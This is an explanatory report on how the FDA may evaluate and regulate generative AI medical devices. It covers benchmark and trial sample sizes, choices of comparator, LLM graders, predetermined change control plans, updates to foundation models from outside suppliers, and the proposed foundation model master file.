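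The trial found no sign that the model caused serious harm, but it was too small to rule out rare harms. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest differences in events such as hospitalization and death would take more than 100,000 patients. The earlier example needed only 3,000 cases because showing that one rate is below a limit takes far fewer patients than comparing two low rates. Few companies could afford a trial of more than 100,000 patients before they had a product to sell, so even the most rigorous method on the FDA's list would leave some uncertainty about rare harms.

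### Better than whom?

For open-ended outputs, the FDA suggests comparing a device's results with a panel of qualified clinicians whose consensus reflects the standard of care, or "a median clinician in practice," as Axios reported. It also asks whether to compare a device with generalists or specialists.

A device can look better or worse depending on what it is compared with. In the study by Bean and colleagues, the models working alone chose the right action 56.3% of the time, far short of the doctors' consensus that served as the answer key. They still did better than the participants, ordinary people who as a whole were right only 43% of the time. But participants with a chatbot did not differ significantly from those without one in their choice of action.

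For many devices, this last kind of comparison is the most useful. The FDA notes that the right thing to evaluate may be the "human-AI team" instead of the AI alone. The team can do better or worse than the software alone. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (2026) reports a randomized trial of AMIE, a research model, in which general cardiologists found clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of its responses. When cardiologists used the model and checked its work, they caught most of the hallucinations and made fewer errors overall. But Bean and colleagues cite an earlier study in which radiologists with AI assistance read chest X-rays no better than radiologists without it, and both did worse than the AI alone.

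The Kenyan trial shows in more detail how a clinician and a model can fall short as a team. Experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the model had raised its most serious type of alert. They rated its advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of cases and as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 4%. The clinical officers followed the advice fully in only about a fifth of the cases, and the experts judged their decisions about whether to follow it justified in just 28%. A test of the model's advice alone would not have shown how the officers responded to it.

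The FDA also asks whether to compare some devices with what patients would get without them, such as a long wait for a specialist or no care at all. This comparison would favor devices meant for places with few doctors. A triage chatbot that is worse than the median clinician might still help someone who can't see a clinician. But people who could see one might use the chatbot instead, so a company relying on this comparison would need to show who its users are.

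### Who grades the answers?

Someone has to judge open-ended answers, whereas a multiple-choice exam needs only an answer key. The FDA suggests that companies choose their methods and passing scores in advance, and that the judges be independent of both the device company and the model's developer. Human experts are adaptable, but they are expensive and their judgments are subjective, according to the FDA's summary of a 2024 talk to the advisory committee by Dr. Badano, an agency scientist.

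A company could instead have another language model grade the outputs. Badano's team was already developing automated ways to check the factual accuracy of radiology summaries written by generative AI. He warned that such evaluation needs careful oversight to avoid problems such as leakage between models. A grader might also make the same mistakes as the device, particularly if both use the same foundation model.

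In the discussion paper, the FDA writes that its expectations about independence "would still be applicable when the expert adjudicator is itself an LLM." Innolitics, a consultancy, takes this to mean that a model can serve as a judge if it is independent and qualified. This reading is reasonable, though Innolitics sells such grading systems and has campaigned for them since 2024. Innolitics suggests having experts grade 1,000 reports, then training a model on their judgments to grade the next 9,000. In its proposed method, engineers and radiologists audit the grader and should agree with it more than 95% of the time.

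A 95% agreement rate may be enough to estimate how often a device makes common errors, but not to show that dangerous errors are rare. If the grader is wrong in 5% of 3,000 cases, it misjudges 150 of them. A device that fails once in 1,000 cases would fail in only about three of the 3,000. Doctors can correct false alarms by reviewing the flagged cases, but missed failures are worse because nobody looks at those cases again. If a grader catches only 80% of dangerous answers, a company needs about 3,750 clean cases, instead of 3,000, to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. To establish the 80% figure, the company also has to find enough dangerous answers to test the grader on.

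### Objections to the approach

Lenz's complaint that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are new names for verification and validation matters in practice because companies already have to document verification and validation in their quality management systems. The maker of a product that combines generative AI with ordinary software may not know whether to describe the same kind of test in two different ways. Kayla Cristales, a lawyer at Haynes Boone, told MedTech Dive that the paper was an "open acknowledgement that this is a totally different beast." Her view differs from Lenz's but is compatible with it, because the tests have the same purpose as before but companies have to do something quite different to carry them out.

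Lenz's other, more serious objection is that the FDA discusses how to test generative devices but not how to write design inputs for them when the outputs vary and the product may keep changing. Design inputs are the requirements a product must meet, and device makers normally write them first and derive the passing score for each test from them. Lenz says the question of how to write them should arguably come before any discussion of risk and testing.

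A company could partly test such a device by turning some of the ten benchmarking elements into measurable requirements. For the triage chatbot, the element on emergencies might become "sends at least 99% of patients who report stroke symptoms to emergency care." The company would then need about 300 stroke cases with no failures, or more if it allows for some. But the FDA has not indicated whether 99% would be acceptable, and requirements such as "communicates clearly" are much harder to turn into a number.

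The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects to the word "competency." It wants the FDA to evaluate how a device performs specific tasks for its intended use, without implying that it has general or human-like competence. The tasks it lists include gathering information from patients, identifying treatment options and recognizing when someone needs more urgent care. These are close to the FDA's own elements, and the agency has said it would evaluate each device for its intended use, so the two sides disagree less about the tests than about what passing them would mean.

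The Chamber has a point about that. A doctor who passes a licensing exam may treat many conditions that the exam didn't cover, because licensing is based on the assumption that a doctor's skills are general. The study by Bean and colleagues is a reason not to assume this about software, since skill at answering exam questions did not even carry over to conversations about the same conditions. If the FDA keeps the word "competency", hospitals and patients could take it to cover more than a device's maker tested.

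Companies also don't know how much testing is enough because, as Covington points out, the FDA does not say what evidence each region of its two-axis grid requires. The maker of the triage chatbot can tell that its product is fairly risky, but not whether the agency would want 300 cases or 30,000, or whether actors could replace a clinical trial. Innolitics tells its clients that the grid determines how far up the list of five methods a device must go, which is more than the FDA has said. Until the agency sets out what it expects, a company can ask reviewers about its study design before applying, but it will have to propose the numbers itself.

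## Which changes to a generative AI device can be approved in advance?

A test result applies only to the version tested, and companies revise generative AI products often. According to Crowell & Moring, a device may change through its model, its prompts (the developers' written instructions to the model), the way it looks up documents, its guardrails, the code that coordinates these parts, or its user interface. Some of these changes take minutes. A company needs to know which changes it may make on its own and which the FDA has to review first. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets the FDA review some changes in advance, as part of an application for the device.

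### When a change needs a new submission

By default, a company whose device the FDA cleared through a 510(k) needs a new 510(k) for any change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, or that is a major change to its intended use (21 CFR 807.81(a)(3)). Federal regulations require the new application to include data showing that the company has considered how the change might affect safety and effectiveness. The same rule covers devices that the FDA has put in class II through De Novo. The rule is stricter for devices with premarket approval, whose makers generally need approval for any change that affects safety or effectiveness, even if the effect isn't significant.

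Other changes to a device's design don't need a new submission, but the company still has to review, approve and document them internally, as the FDA reminded UpDoc in its clearance letter. The company decides for itself which kind of change it is making. If it wrongly skips a submission, the law treats the device as adulterated and misbranded, and the FDA can take action.

The rule is hard to apply to language models because it depends on what a change *could* do. With ordinary software, an engineer can often trace which functions an edit touches and rule out an effect on the rest, but a new sentence in a prompt can influence anything the model writes. On a strict reading, nearly every prompt edit would need a new 510(k), and UpDoc's 510(k) took 85 days. On a loose reading, a company could change how its device behaves with every patient and record the change only in its own files.

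### The exception for changes the FDA has already reviewed

Congress created an exception in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A company does not need a new 510(k) or a premarket approval supplement for a change that is consistent with a PCCP the FDA has cleared or approved. The FDA can set performance requirements for such changes. It can also require updated labeling, and notice if the changed device does not work as intended.

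The FDA had described these plans in its 2019 discussion paper on AI devices. It issued draft guidance in April 2023 and a final version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), on December 4, 2024. The current edition (FDA, 2025) has the same title and recommends the same three-part plan. It came out on August 18, 2025, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) report in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that this edition covers all three routes to market and includes a decision flowchart and example scenarios.

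By law, every change in a plan must keep the device within its intended use, and a 510(k) device must also remain substantially equivalent to its predicate. In the 2024 edition, the FDA added that changes should generally stay within the device's indications for use, which describe the condition and patients it is for. The agency thinks it would struggle to judge most changes to the indications in advance, but it allows exceptions, such as naming an additional product that the device works with. In draft guidance on PCCPs for all devices, the FDA gave examples of changes that would generally still need a new submission. They include selling a prescription device over the counter and removing a contraindication (a warning about who should not use the device), according to JD Supra's *FDA promotes pre-approval for changes to devices, LDTs via PCCPs*.

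The FDA treats the plan as one of the device's technological characteristics, so 510(k) reviewers consider it when they compare the device with its predicate. A company therefore can't get a simple product cleared and then use a broad plan to turn it into something that would have needed a De Novo request.

Section 515C also limits which version of a device competitors can use as a predicate. A company that chooses a predicate with a PCCP must compare its own device with the version the FDA authorized, without any changes made under the plan. The updated version can become a predicate only after the FDA clears it in a later submission. If the maker of the first report-drafting tool improved it for three years under a plan, a second company might have to compare its product with a version that nobody uses anymore.

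The FDA authorizes PCCPs for De Novo devices under its classification power in section 513(f)(2) instead of section 515C. When it authorizes one for an AI device, it expects to write special controls, which may include requirements for the plan. The first De Novo for a drafting tool could therefore influence how later companies manage changes to similar tools.

### What a plan contains

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples from 2024 resembles the X-ray drafter. A company sells software that checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes and moves suspicious X-rays up the radiologist's queue. The company wants to retrain the software to make it more sensitive, and also wants it to support more models of X-ray machine.

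The first part of its plan, the **description of modifications**, would list these two changes, along with the current and target sensitivity. The FDA recommends a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test. The company should also explain how often it expects to update the software, whether people or software will carry out the updates, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

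The second part, the **modification protocol**, explains how the company will make each change, including how it will collect and label new data, retrain the model, test the result, and release the update. The company sets the passing scores in advance and keeps the test data away from the developers who train the model. If the new version fails, the company must record the failure and cannot release the change. It can repeat the test only if it traces the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan.

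The third part, the **impact assessment**, weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination. For example, retraining might raise the software's sensitivity on the old X-ray machines but make it less reliable on the new ones.

In the FDA's scenario, the company reaches its target, finds that the software works equally well on the new machines, and updates the labeling without needing a new submission. The company also uses the same X-rays to train the model to spot pneumothorax, or a collapsed lung. Although this function is as accurate as the original, the company would still need a new submission to add it because the plan did not include it.

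The FDA also recommends that companies tell users that the device has a PCCP and describe each change when they make it. Public summaries should outline the planned changes and how the company will test them. UpDoc's summary, for instance, lists its five categories of change.

Under the 2024 guidance, a company can add a PCCP to a device already on the market through a new submission, and it generally needs a new submission to change an authorized plan. Companies therefore don't have to submit the plan with their initial application, as Crowell & Moring says they do, but the firm's advice to start on it during product design is still sensible. If the FDA finds problems with a plan that the company can't resolve, the agency may authorize the device once the company withdraws the plan.

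### Where generative AI strains the method

Most applications with PCCPs that the FDA had reviewed by December 2024 were for devices that use machine learning, and the agency tailored much of its guidance to them. Retraining a detector on new data suits a PCCP well because the detector's task stays the same and the company can measure the improvement with one or two numbers. At the FDA's 2024 advisory committee meeting, the Innolitics speaker compared a PCCP to "test-driven development", in which programmers write the tests before the code, except that the FDA approves the tests in advance.

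Prompt edits are harder to plan because a company often learns which edit it needs only after users run into a problem. A plan to "edit the prompt to improve performance" would be vague. The company could instead define a kind of edit, such as edits that don't alter the list of findings or the report format, and then retest everything the device does. The FDA's guidance offers some support for this approach: "more comprehensive testing can potentially support a broader set of proposed modifications."

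A new version may also gain abilities that nobody planned. The FDA gives the example of hospital software that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The maker retrains it and finds that it can now predict instability. The maker would need a new submission to advertise this ability, because its plan included no methods for testing predictions.

That company can choose not to use the new ability, because its software still only sounds an alarm. A company with a generative device may not have that choice. If a new version of the X-ray drafter starts commenting on rib fractures, the comments will appear in the drafts whether or not the company claims its product detects fractures. The company could add a filter that removes any finding not on an approved list, but the filter would have to recognize a fracture however the model described it. A plan for a generative device therefore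 needs tests for what the device should not write, as well as for its accuracy on its intended tasks.

### Three changes to an X-ray report drafter

Suppose the FDA has authorized a report-drafting tool through De Novo and put it in class II. The tool covers a fixed list of findings on adult chest X-rays, and a radiologist edits and signs every report. None of the six hypothetical devices in the FDA's 2024 guidance writes text, so the routes below are inferences from the rules.

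| Change | Without a PCCP | With a PCCP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rewording the prompt to reduce false findings | Probably a new 510(k), since the tool could also start missing real findings | Possible, if the FDA accepts a plan for a kind of edit |
| Adding a new edition of a guideline that the tool consults | A new 510(k) if the new advice could significantly affect patients' care; otherwise an internal record | A good fit, if the plan names the guideline and explains how to test each new edition |
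| Fine-tuning the model on a new hospital's X-rays and reports | Probably a new 510(k) | The best fit, if the hospital's patients are within the indications for use |

#### Rewording the prompt

Developers might tell the model to mention a finding only when the evidence for it is clear. To test this change, they could run the old and new versions on the same X-rays and have radiologists mark each draft that contains a clinically significant error. The plan might allow the change only if the share of drafts with such errors rises by no more than one percentage point.

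The company needs roughly *n* = 6.2 × *c* / *m*² X-rays, where *m* is the margin of one point, or 0.01, and *c* is the share of X-rays on which only one version makes a significant error. If *c* is 5%, that is about 3,100 X-rays. A new prompt exactly as good as the old one would then have an 80% chance of passing, and one a full point worse would have a 5% chance. If the company used different X-rays for each version instead of the same ones for both, and about 4.8% of drafts had significant errors, as in Nina Kottler's example, it would need about 5,700 for each version.

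An overall error rate can still hide a serious problem with one finding. If one X-ray in 100 shows a collapsed lung, a sample of 3,100 will include only about 31 such X-rays, so the company would need a separate test for this finding. About 250 X-rays with a collapsed lung would be enough for a margin of five points if the two versions disagree on 10% of them.

But a company can't simply add a test like this for every finding. Suppose the tool covers 100 findings and a harmless edit has a 99% chance of passing each test. If the tests are independent, the edit has a 37% chance of passing all of them. Under the FDA's guidance, the company could not release the edit if it failed even one test. In its plan, the company would probably have to test the most dangerous findings separately and group the rest. The FDA has not said how many separate tests it would want or what margin it would accept.

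The company could also end up with a worse rewording that passed by chance. If its developers try 20 rewordings that are each a full point worse than the original, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The real chance would be lower if the rewordings tended to pass or fail together, but the plan should still limit the number of attempts or require new X-rays for the final test.

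Some prompt edits may not need this much work. Telling the model to write measurements in millimeters instead of centimeters seems minor enough to document internally. The company would still have to check that the model converts the numbers correctly, because reporting a nodule as ten times its actual size could lead to unnecessary treatment.

#### Updating a source that the tool consults

When the tool finds a lung nodule, it might look up a medical society's guideline to suggest when the patient should have another scan. If the society then publishes a new edition, some patients will get different advice even though the model hasn't changed.

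The plan could name the guideline and let the company replace it with later editions. The company would test whether the tool finds the right passage and applies it correctly to nodules of different sizes in patients with different risks. If the tool made no mistakes in 300 varied cases, the company could rule out an error rate above about 1%. The company would also have to confirm that the tool had stopped using the old edition and that the rest of the report hadn't changed.

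But the company can't reuse its old answer key, because some of the old answers are now wrong. In one of the FDA's examples, the maker of software that recommends ventilator settings retrains it as its plan allows, but has to use a different reference standard (the method for deciding which answers are correct) from the one in its protocol. The FDA concludes that this maker needs a new submission, even though the plan covered the change itself. The maker of the drafting tool could avoid this by explaining in its plan how radiologists will write a new key for each edition. For example, two radiologists could apply the new guideline independently, and a third could settle any disagreements.

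Adding a different source could take the tool outside its plan. If the company added a guideline on treating pneumonia, the tool might start recommending antibiotics. That would probably change the intended use, and no amount of testing under a PCCP would make that acceptable. Giving the tool access to patients' earlier reports is a harder case. The FDA allows for "limited modifications related to new types of inputs," such as adding a patient's age. An old report contains far more information than an age, and the tool could copy any mistakes in it into the new draft.

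#### Fine-tuning on a new hospital's data

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset. It is the change that most resembles the FDA's examples, which include retraining the feeding-tube software on new X-rays and adapting the ventilator software to particular sites.

The plan might require the new version to make significantly fewer errors at the new hospital and to be no more than one point worse elsewhere. The second test matters because a model can lose skills when developers train it on narrow data. If the hospital treats few patients with tuberculosis, for example, the fine-tuned model might become worse at recognizing it.

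The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the most recent version. If the company compared it only with the most recent one, small losses could add up unnoticed. For example, if an update passed whenever it scored less than one point worse than the previous version, ten updates could all pass and still leave the tool almost ten points worse than the one the FDA reviewed.

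The main uncertainty is what test data the FDA would accept. The FDA generally wants test data from several sites that did not supply the training data. A company that fine-tunes a version for one hospital also has to test it on that hospital's patients, since they are the ones it will serve. It could set aside X-rays from patients who were not in the training data, but the FDA might not consider them independent enough. The hospital's own reports are also an imperfect standard to test against. If its radiologists tend to overlook small nodules, the model can learn to overlook them too, and a test based on their reports would count those misses as correct.

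The company would also have to decide whether to give the new version to every hospital or only to this one. The FDA permits local versions if the plan explains what would justify them. But a company that supplies 50 hospitals could have 50 versions to test and monitor, and the labeling at each hospital would have to describe the version in use there. If the new hospital treated only children, the plan would not help, because the authorized tool is for adults.

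### Devices that keep learning

For each of these changes, the company makes a new version, tests it and then releases it. A device with continuous learning, however, updates its own model while people use it. The drafting tool might learn from each correction a radiologist makes, so the version at the end of the day differs from the one the hospital started with.

In the 2024 edition of its guidance, the FDA wrote that it would consider plans for automatic changes, while recognizing that such changes make a device more complex. It suggested that companies set clear boundaries on what an automatic update may change, and discuss their plans with reviewers before applying. It also asks whether a company will have a way to return devices to an earlier version if an update goes wrong. As of November 2024, however, the agency had not authorized any device that keeps learning in use.

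A plan can handle automatic updates most easily if they happen in batches. The software could collect a month of corrections, retrain a copy of the model, run the tests and release the copy only if it passes. Hospitals would keep using the old version in the meantime. If the tool learned from each correction immediately, the company would have no time to test it before the next patient. Testing would be expensive, though. A company that tested every update on new X-rays, to keep the test valid, might need radiologists to review about 3,100 of them each month.

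Corrections can also be misleading. A radiologist may delete a sentence because it is wrong or because they prefer shorter reports. If the model can't distinguish these reasons, it could learn to leave out true findings.

Some generative products can change without retraining. A chatbot might save notes about earlier conversations and refer to them later, so its answers gradually change while the model stays the same. The FDA's definition of automatic changes refers to modifications of the AI model, so it's unclear whether saved notes would count. A company could treat note-saving as a fixed feature and test the device with many sets of notes, but it would have to do this before the FDA authorized the product.

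Lenz sees a related gap in the Quality Management System Regulation, which has governed device makers' quality systems since February 2026. Under the regulation, a design change to a device already on sale triggers new verification. A generative device may change continuously, or its performance may drift without anyone changing it. If patients start describing their symptoms differently, for example, a triage chatbot could become less accurate even though the company has no edit to record. Lenz thinks PCCPs could help with changes to these devices, but that the FDA may also need to update the regulation. A PCCP alone can't solve drift, because it covers changes the company plans to make.

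### What the FDA asks about changes

According to Arnold & Porter, the controls on changes that the FDA considers in its 2026 discussion paper range from the company documenting a change in its quality management system to the FDA authorizing the change before it is made. Innolitics identifies Question 22 as the one about which changes companies could handle within the quality system. The FDA asks separately about changes made by the supplier of a foundation model, which a device maker may not be able to plan.

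Covington reports that the FDA could also expect stricter change management for higher-risk devices. The same prompt edit might then need only an internal record in a tool that gives general information, but prior authorization in one that prescribes drugs. This would be a reasonable starting point, but it doesn't account for the size of the change. Fixing a spelling mistake in the prompt of a high-risk device may matter less than replacing the model in a low-risk one.

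The FDA also suggests that a company could check a modified device by repeating its original benchmarks ("re-benchmarked against the same capabilities," as quoted by Innolitics). A PCCP is one way to arrange this. This approach suits generative AI because the company doesn't have to predict every edit. It would agree with the FDA on tests and passing scores, and could then make any edit of an agreed kind as long as the device still passed. It could rerun most of the tests automatically, often within a day.

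Repeating the benchmarks would be good evidence that a device has kept the abilities they measure, but weaker evidence about anything else. For example, the original tests might not include rib fractures if the original tool never mentioned them. The company would also have to replace some of the test questions regularly, because reusing them after every edit would make the results too optimistic.

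Benchmarks can also miss a change in how people use the device. For example, a new prompt might make the drafts read more smoothly without changing the number of errors. Radiologists might then trust the drafts more and catch fewer errors, so patients would be worse off even though every benchmark score stayed the same. For edits that change how a draft looks or reads, the company should also repeat part of its clinical confirmation, such as by giving radiologists drafts with known errors and counting how many they catch.

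The FDA could adopt much of this approach under existing law by accepting the original benchmarks as the modification protocol in a PCCP. Its advice to include only a few specific changes comes from guidance, which doesn't bind the agency, so it could accept broader descriptions of prompt edits. Any PCCP would still be subject to the limits on intended use and substantial equivalence in section 515C. A company that makes a significant change outside a PCCP needs a new 510(k) even if the device passes its old tests again, because 21 CFR 807.81(a)(3) has no exception for good results. The FDA would probably have to amend that regulation to let companies document such changes in their own records instead.

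## What happens when another company owns and updates the underlying model?

With a PCCP, the device maker decides when its product changes. But many generative AI devices will run on another company's foundation model, which that company can change for reasons unrelated to medicine. According to Arnold & Porter, the FDA's discussion paper lists updates by an outside developer as a separate source of change.

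According to Hall Render, the FDA would still hold the device maker responsible for the finished product. This makes sense because the maker chooses the model, writes the prompts and claims a medical purpose. But the model developer's choices also affect patients. The firm notes that a foundation model may influence when a device refuses to answer, which content policies it follows and how it formats its output. The device maker may know little about these.

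The law firm Katten (2026) reports that the FDA asks how its expectations should apply when a device maker does not control the underlying model. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing health care providers want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for safety and performance, because a tool's maker is best equipped to evaluate it. Their argument is about developers and doctors, but the same reasoning applies to a device maker and its model supplier. Only the supplier can check the training data, for example, while the device maker is better placed to test whether the finished product gives patients good advice.

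### An update that nobody announced

Suppose the FDA has put a triage chatbot in class II through De Novo, and the chatbot sends each patient's message to a model on a supplier's servers. The supplier then switches to a newer model that is better at most tasks but more likely to reassure people. The device maker's code hasn't changed, and the chatbot seems to work normally.

The maker could have avoided this through version pinning, which means asking the supplier for one particular version of the model instead of whichever is newest. Innolitics advises device companies to negotiate pinning and notice of changes with their suppliers now. But even with a pinned model, a supplier might change a safety filter or the software that runs the model, and either change could affect the chatbot's answers.

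#### Noticing the change

Routine testing can catch some of these changes. In a list of questions for the FDA published in October 2024, Innolitics asked whether repeating a performance test every night would be enough to show that a cloud supplier had not changed its model. The 2026 discussion paper raises the same problem in Question 24 but does not endorse nightly tests. According to Covington, the FDA asks what contracts and technical controls could help makers detect and respond to updates.

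Nightly tests detect large changes more reliably than small ones. Suppose the chatbot normally misjudges urgency in 5% of cases, and each night the maker tests it on 200 cases drawn at random from a large collection. The maker should see about 10 errors a night. If it investigates whenever there are 20 or more, chance alone will cause about one false alarm a year. An update that doubles the error rate to 10% has about a 90% chance of triggering an investigation within three nights.

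A smaller change is much harder to catch. If the update raises the error rate to 6%, the maker will typically take more than a month to notice. During that time, with 10,000 conversations a day, the chatbot would give about 100 additional wrong answers daily. Rare errors are even harder to catch. If the rate of dangerous answers doubled from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, the test would pick up an average of only one additional dangerous answer every five nights.

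The maker can also send the model the same prompts every night, with as little randomness as the supplier allows, and compare the wording of the answers. This may reveal an update sooner, but it doesn't show whether the update matters to patients. If another company's language model grades the tests, an update to the grader could look like a change in the chatbot.

#### Assessing the change

Once the maker finds the update, it has to decide whether patients can safely keep using the chatbot. It might return to the old version, send every patient to a nurse, or take the product offline. If it corrects the product to reduce a risk to health, it generally has to report the correction to the FDA within 10 working days, under 21 CFR part 806.

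The maker then has to work out what the update changed. It should repeat its original tests, including those for particular groups of patients, and look for problems the old model didn't have. For example, if the supplier has made the model more cautious about discussing drugs, the chatbot might refuse to answer someone who has taken an overdose. Prompts that worked well with the old model may also work badly with the new one.

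An update to the underlying model also raises the legal question of whether the device needs a new 510(k). The rule in 21 CFR 807.81(a)(3) covers a device that is "about to be significantly changed or modified" in its design or components, among other things. It makes no exception for changes that a supplier initiates. But "about to be" implies that the maker knows about a change beforehand. After an unannounced update, a maker could discover that it has been selling a significantly changed device for weeks without the required clearance.

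#### Whether a PCCP could cover it

A PCCP almost certainly could not cover the unannounced update, even if it listed new versions of the foundation model among the planned changes. The device maker has to test a change before releasing it, and this one reached patients untested.

A PCCP is more likely to work for an announced update if the supplier keeps the old version running while the maker tests the new one. The plan could let the maker move to a later version from the same supplier if the chatbot passes its original tests, a fresh set of cases and some review by clinicians. But the FDA recommends describing each change specifically, and the maker may know almost nothing about a model that does not exist yet. Hall Render sees this as a tension between PCCPs and generative AI, and includes foundation model updates among the changes that may be hard to specify in advance.

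The FDA has not said whether it would accept such a plan, and UpDoc's PCCP offers no precedent. The best candidates are probably devices that use the model for a narrow task, such as turning a patient's words into glucose readings, because the maker can test for most of the errors a new version might make.

#### When the old version disappears

Pinning only works while the supplier keeps the old version available. Suppose the supplier gives 180 days' notice before withdrawing it, and the new version changes the chatbot enough to require a 510(k). If testing takes 60 days and the FDA's review takes 85, as UpDoc's did, the maker has 35 days to spare. With 90 days' notice, the maker would lose the old version 55 days before the FDA cleared the updated chatbot.

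If the new version fails the maker's tests, the maker could not release it under a PCCP, and the FDA cannot keep the old version running on the supplier's servers. The maker would have to improve the chatbot's performance with the new model, find another model or stop offering the product. Hospitals that relied on the chatbot would need another way to handle those patients.

A maker can prepare by testing a second supplier's model and including both models in its original application, though this could nearly double the testing. It could also download a model and run it on its own servers, if the license allows. No supplier could then change or withdraw that copy, but the maker would have to maintain it and might miss safety improvements in newer versions.

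### What the quality rules require

Device makers must already select and monitor suppliers according to the risk that the supplied products pose to the finished device. This requirement comes from ISO 13485, an international standard for device companies that the Quality Management System Regulation incorporates. The standard counts services as products, so the requirement can apply to a model that the maker accesses only over the internet.

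The standard also calls for a written agreement, where applicable, that the supplier will notify the maker before making a change that affects whether its product meets the maker's requirements. If the maker learns of a change, it must determine whether the change affects the device.

This notice clause works better for ordinary parts than for foundation models. A battery supplier can usually tell whether a new design still delivers the required voltage, but a model developer can't easily tell whether an update will make another company's chatbot slower to recognize a stroke. A device maker would therefore do better to ask for notice of every change to the model, its filters and the software that runs it than to let the supplier judge which changes matter.

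Hall Render suggests that companies also review their contracts for audit rights, service commitments, incident response and contingency plans. For the triage chatbot, the most valuable terms would probably be long notice of model changes and a guarantee that the old version will stay available until the chatbot's maker has tested the new one and completed any FDA review. If the maker buys access through a cloud platform, it also needs the platform to pass on the model developer's notices promptly.

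The device maker may not be able to get these terms. The regulation requires it to control its suppliers, but does not apply to companies that make only components. A small device company is unlikely to have much bargaining power over a large AI developer whose other customers want frequent updates. If the developer offers only its standard contract, the device maker has to decide whether more testing can make up for the missing terms or whether to choose another supplier.

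### The foundation model device master file

Contracts can help a device maker learn about updates, but a developer may still refuse to reveal how it built its model. The FDA therefore suggests a voluntary foundation model device master file, through which the developer would give confidential information directly to the agency.

The FDA already uses master files for other parts of devices. A supplier can submit confidential details about a component or manufacturing process, then authorize particular customers to cite them. When reviewing an application for premarket approval, for example, the FDA will not consider information from another company's master file without that company's written permission (21 CFR 814.20). Reviewers use the file to assess applications that cite it, but do not approve the file itself.

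For the triage chatbot, the model developer would submit a master file to the FDA and give the device maker written permission to cite it. The maker would include that permission in its application, and FDA reviewers could read the developer's confidential information without the maker seeing it. Developers and platform providers could both submit files under the FDA's proposal, according to Covington. Innolitics reports that the master file program was suggested before the discussion paper, in FDA minutes from 2024, for a model used as a component in another company's device.

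Hall Render lists what a file might contain:

- the model's architecture and the sources of its training data
- the uses it supports, its known limitations and the ways it fails
- its results on health care benchmarks, including results for different patient groups
- its safety guardrails
- the developer's commitments about updates
- whether audit logs are available

Some of this would help reviewers judge the device maker's own evidence. For instance, they could check whether the training data included test questions from a public benchmark. A single file could also save the FDA from reviewing the same information separately for each device that uses the model.

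The file would not authorize the model for any medical use. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that device companies would still have to show safety and effectiveness independently. Two products built on the same model, such as a triage chatbot and an X-ray report drafter, would each need their own evidence.

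#### The capsule comparison

Brigid Bondoc, a partner at the law firm Morrison Foerster, told MedTech Dive that the proposal resembles how the FDA handles some drug ingredients. A company that makes gel capsules may not want to reveal its ingredients or manufacturing process to a drug company, but the FDA needs those details to assess a drug that uses the capsule. In Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA's approach to generative AI* (2026), Bondoc describes the model file as "a way for the regulator to get information about the foundation models."

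The comparison explains the confidentiality well, but a capsule has a much narrower function than a foundation model. The drug company can measure how quickly the capsule dissolves and whether it reacts with the drug. The chatbot maker can't test everything the model might write, so it has a greater need for the information it isn't allowed to see. A confidential file would help the FDA's reviewers but might not help the maker find its product's risks.

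Under the rule for drug master files, 21 CFR 314.420, a company must notify everyone it has authorized to cite information in its file before changing that information, so that they can update their own applications. The FDA's list for foundation models includes "update notification commitments," as quoted by Innolitics, but the file containing them would be voluntary. The notices would protect patients only if device makers received them directly and early enough to test the new version.

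### Would developers use it?

According to Innolitics, the FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" information and asks in Question 25 what would make a voluntary file useful. Medical devices may be a small part of a developer's business. A file would take staff time to prepare and maintain, and promising to give notice or keep old versions available could make the developer's other work harder.

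Device companies would gain more than model developers from the sharing of information that makes devices easier to clear, but Innolitics argues that developers could attract customers by providing it. That might persuade a developer that has many medical customers or is trying to win them from a competitor, but it is less likely to persuade one whose customers have few alternatives.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents both model providers and device makers, wants the FDA to focus on how a device performs in its intended use. This suits model providers because it emphasizes the finished product, but device makers can also make their case without knowing everything about the model. A maker that tests its chatbot thoroughly can show how often the chatbot gives bad advice, even if the maker can't explain why.

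Developers could also file very little. Covington reports that they might submit information through model cards, documents that describe a model's abilities and limitations. If a developer has already published the card, filing it with the FDA would be easy but would give reviewers no new information. The file would be most useful if it included what developers usually keep private, such as details of the training data and failures found in internal tests.

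Keeping the file current would be another problem. A file about one version may contain little that applies to the next, and reviewers might not look at it again until another company cites it. Kayla Cristales, the Haynes Boone lawyer, told MedTech Dive that the FDA may end up "heavily relying on the companies themselves to provide updates" as devices evolve. The FDA could make a file more reliable by asking developers to identify the exact version it describes and add an entry for each new one. Device makers would still need to test each new version, because even an accurate file couldn't show how an update affects their own product.

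The proposal is voluntary, so the device maker can still apply if the developer refuses to file anything. The maker would have to rely on public information and tests of the finished device. That may be enough for a product with a narrow task and strong safeguards. For a chatbot that gives urgent medical advice, reviewers might want more testing or narrower claims. If too much uncertainty remained, the maker might have to switch to a model whose developer will share more.

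## Can monitoring after sale make up for weaker evidence before it?

Even careful testing may leave some questions about a generative AI device unanswered, and the supplier of the underlying model may change it after the FDA's review. In its discussion paper, the agency therefore asks whether it could accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before sale in return for stronger monitoring afterward.

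Innolitics, which proposed this exchange to the FDA's advisers in 2024, considers it the most important idea in the paper. It argues that monitoring measures the version of a device that patients are using, while a premarket study measures one version in one group of patients, months before launch. It adds that the company has to pay for that study before it earns anything. In a 2025 request for comments on AI devices, the FDA noted that retrospective tests and static benchmarks are not designed to predict how a device behaves in changing real-world conditions, according to Medical Device Network.

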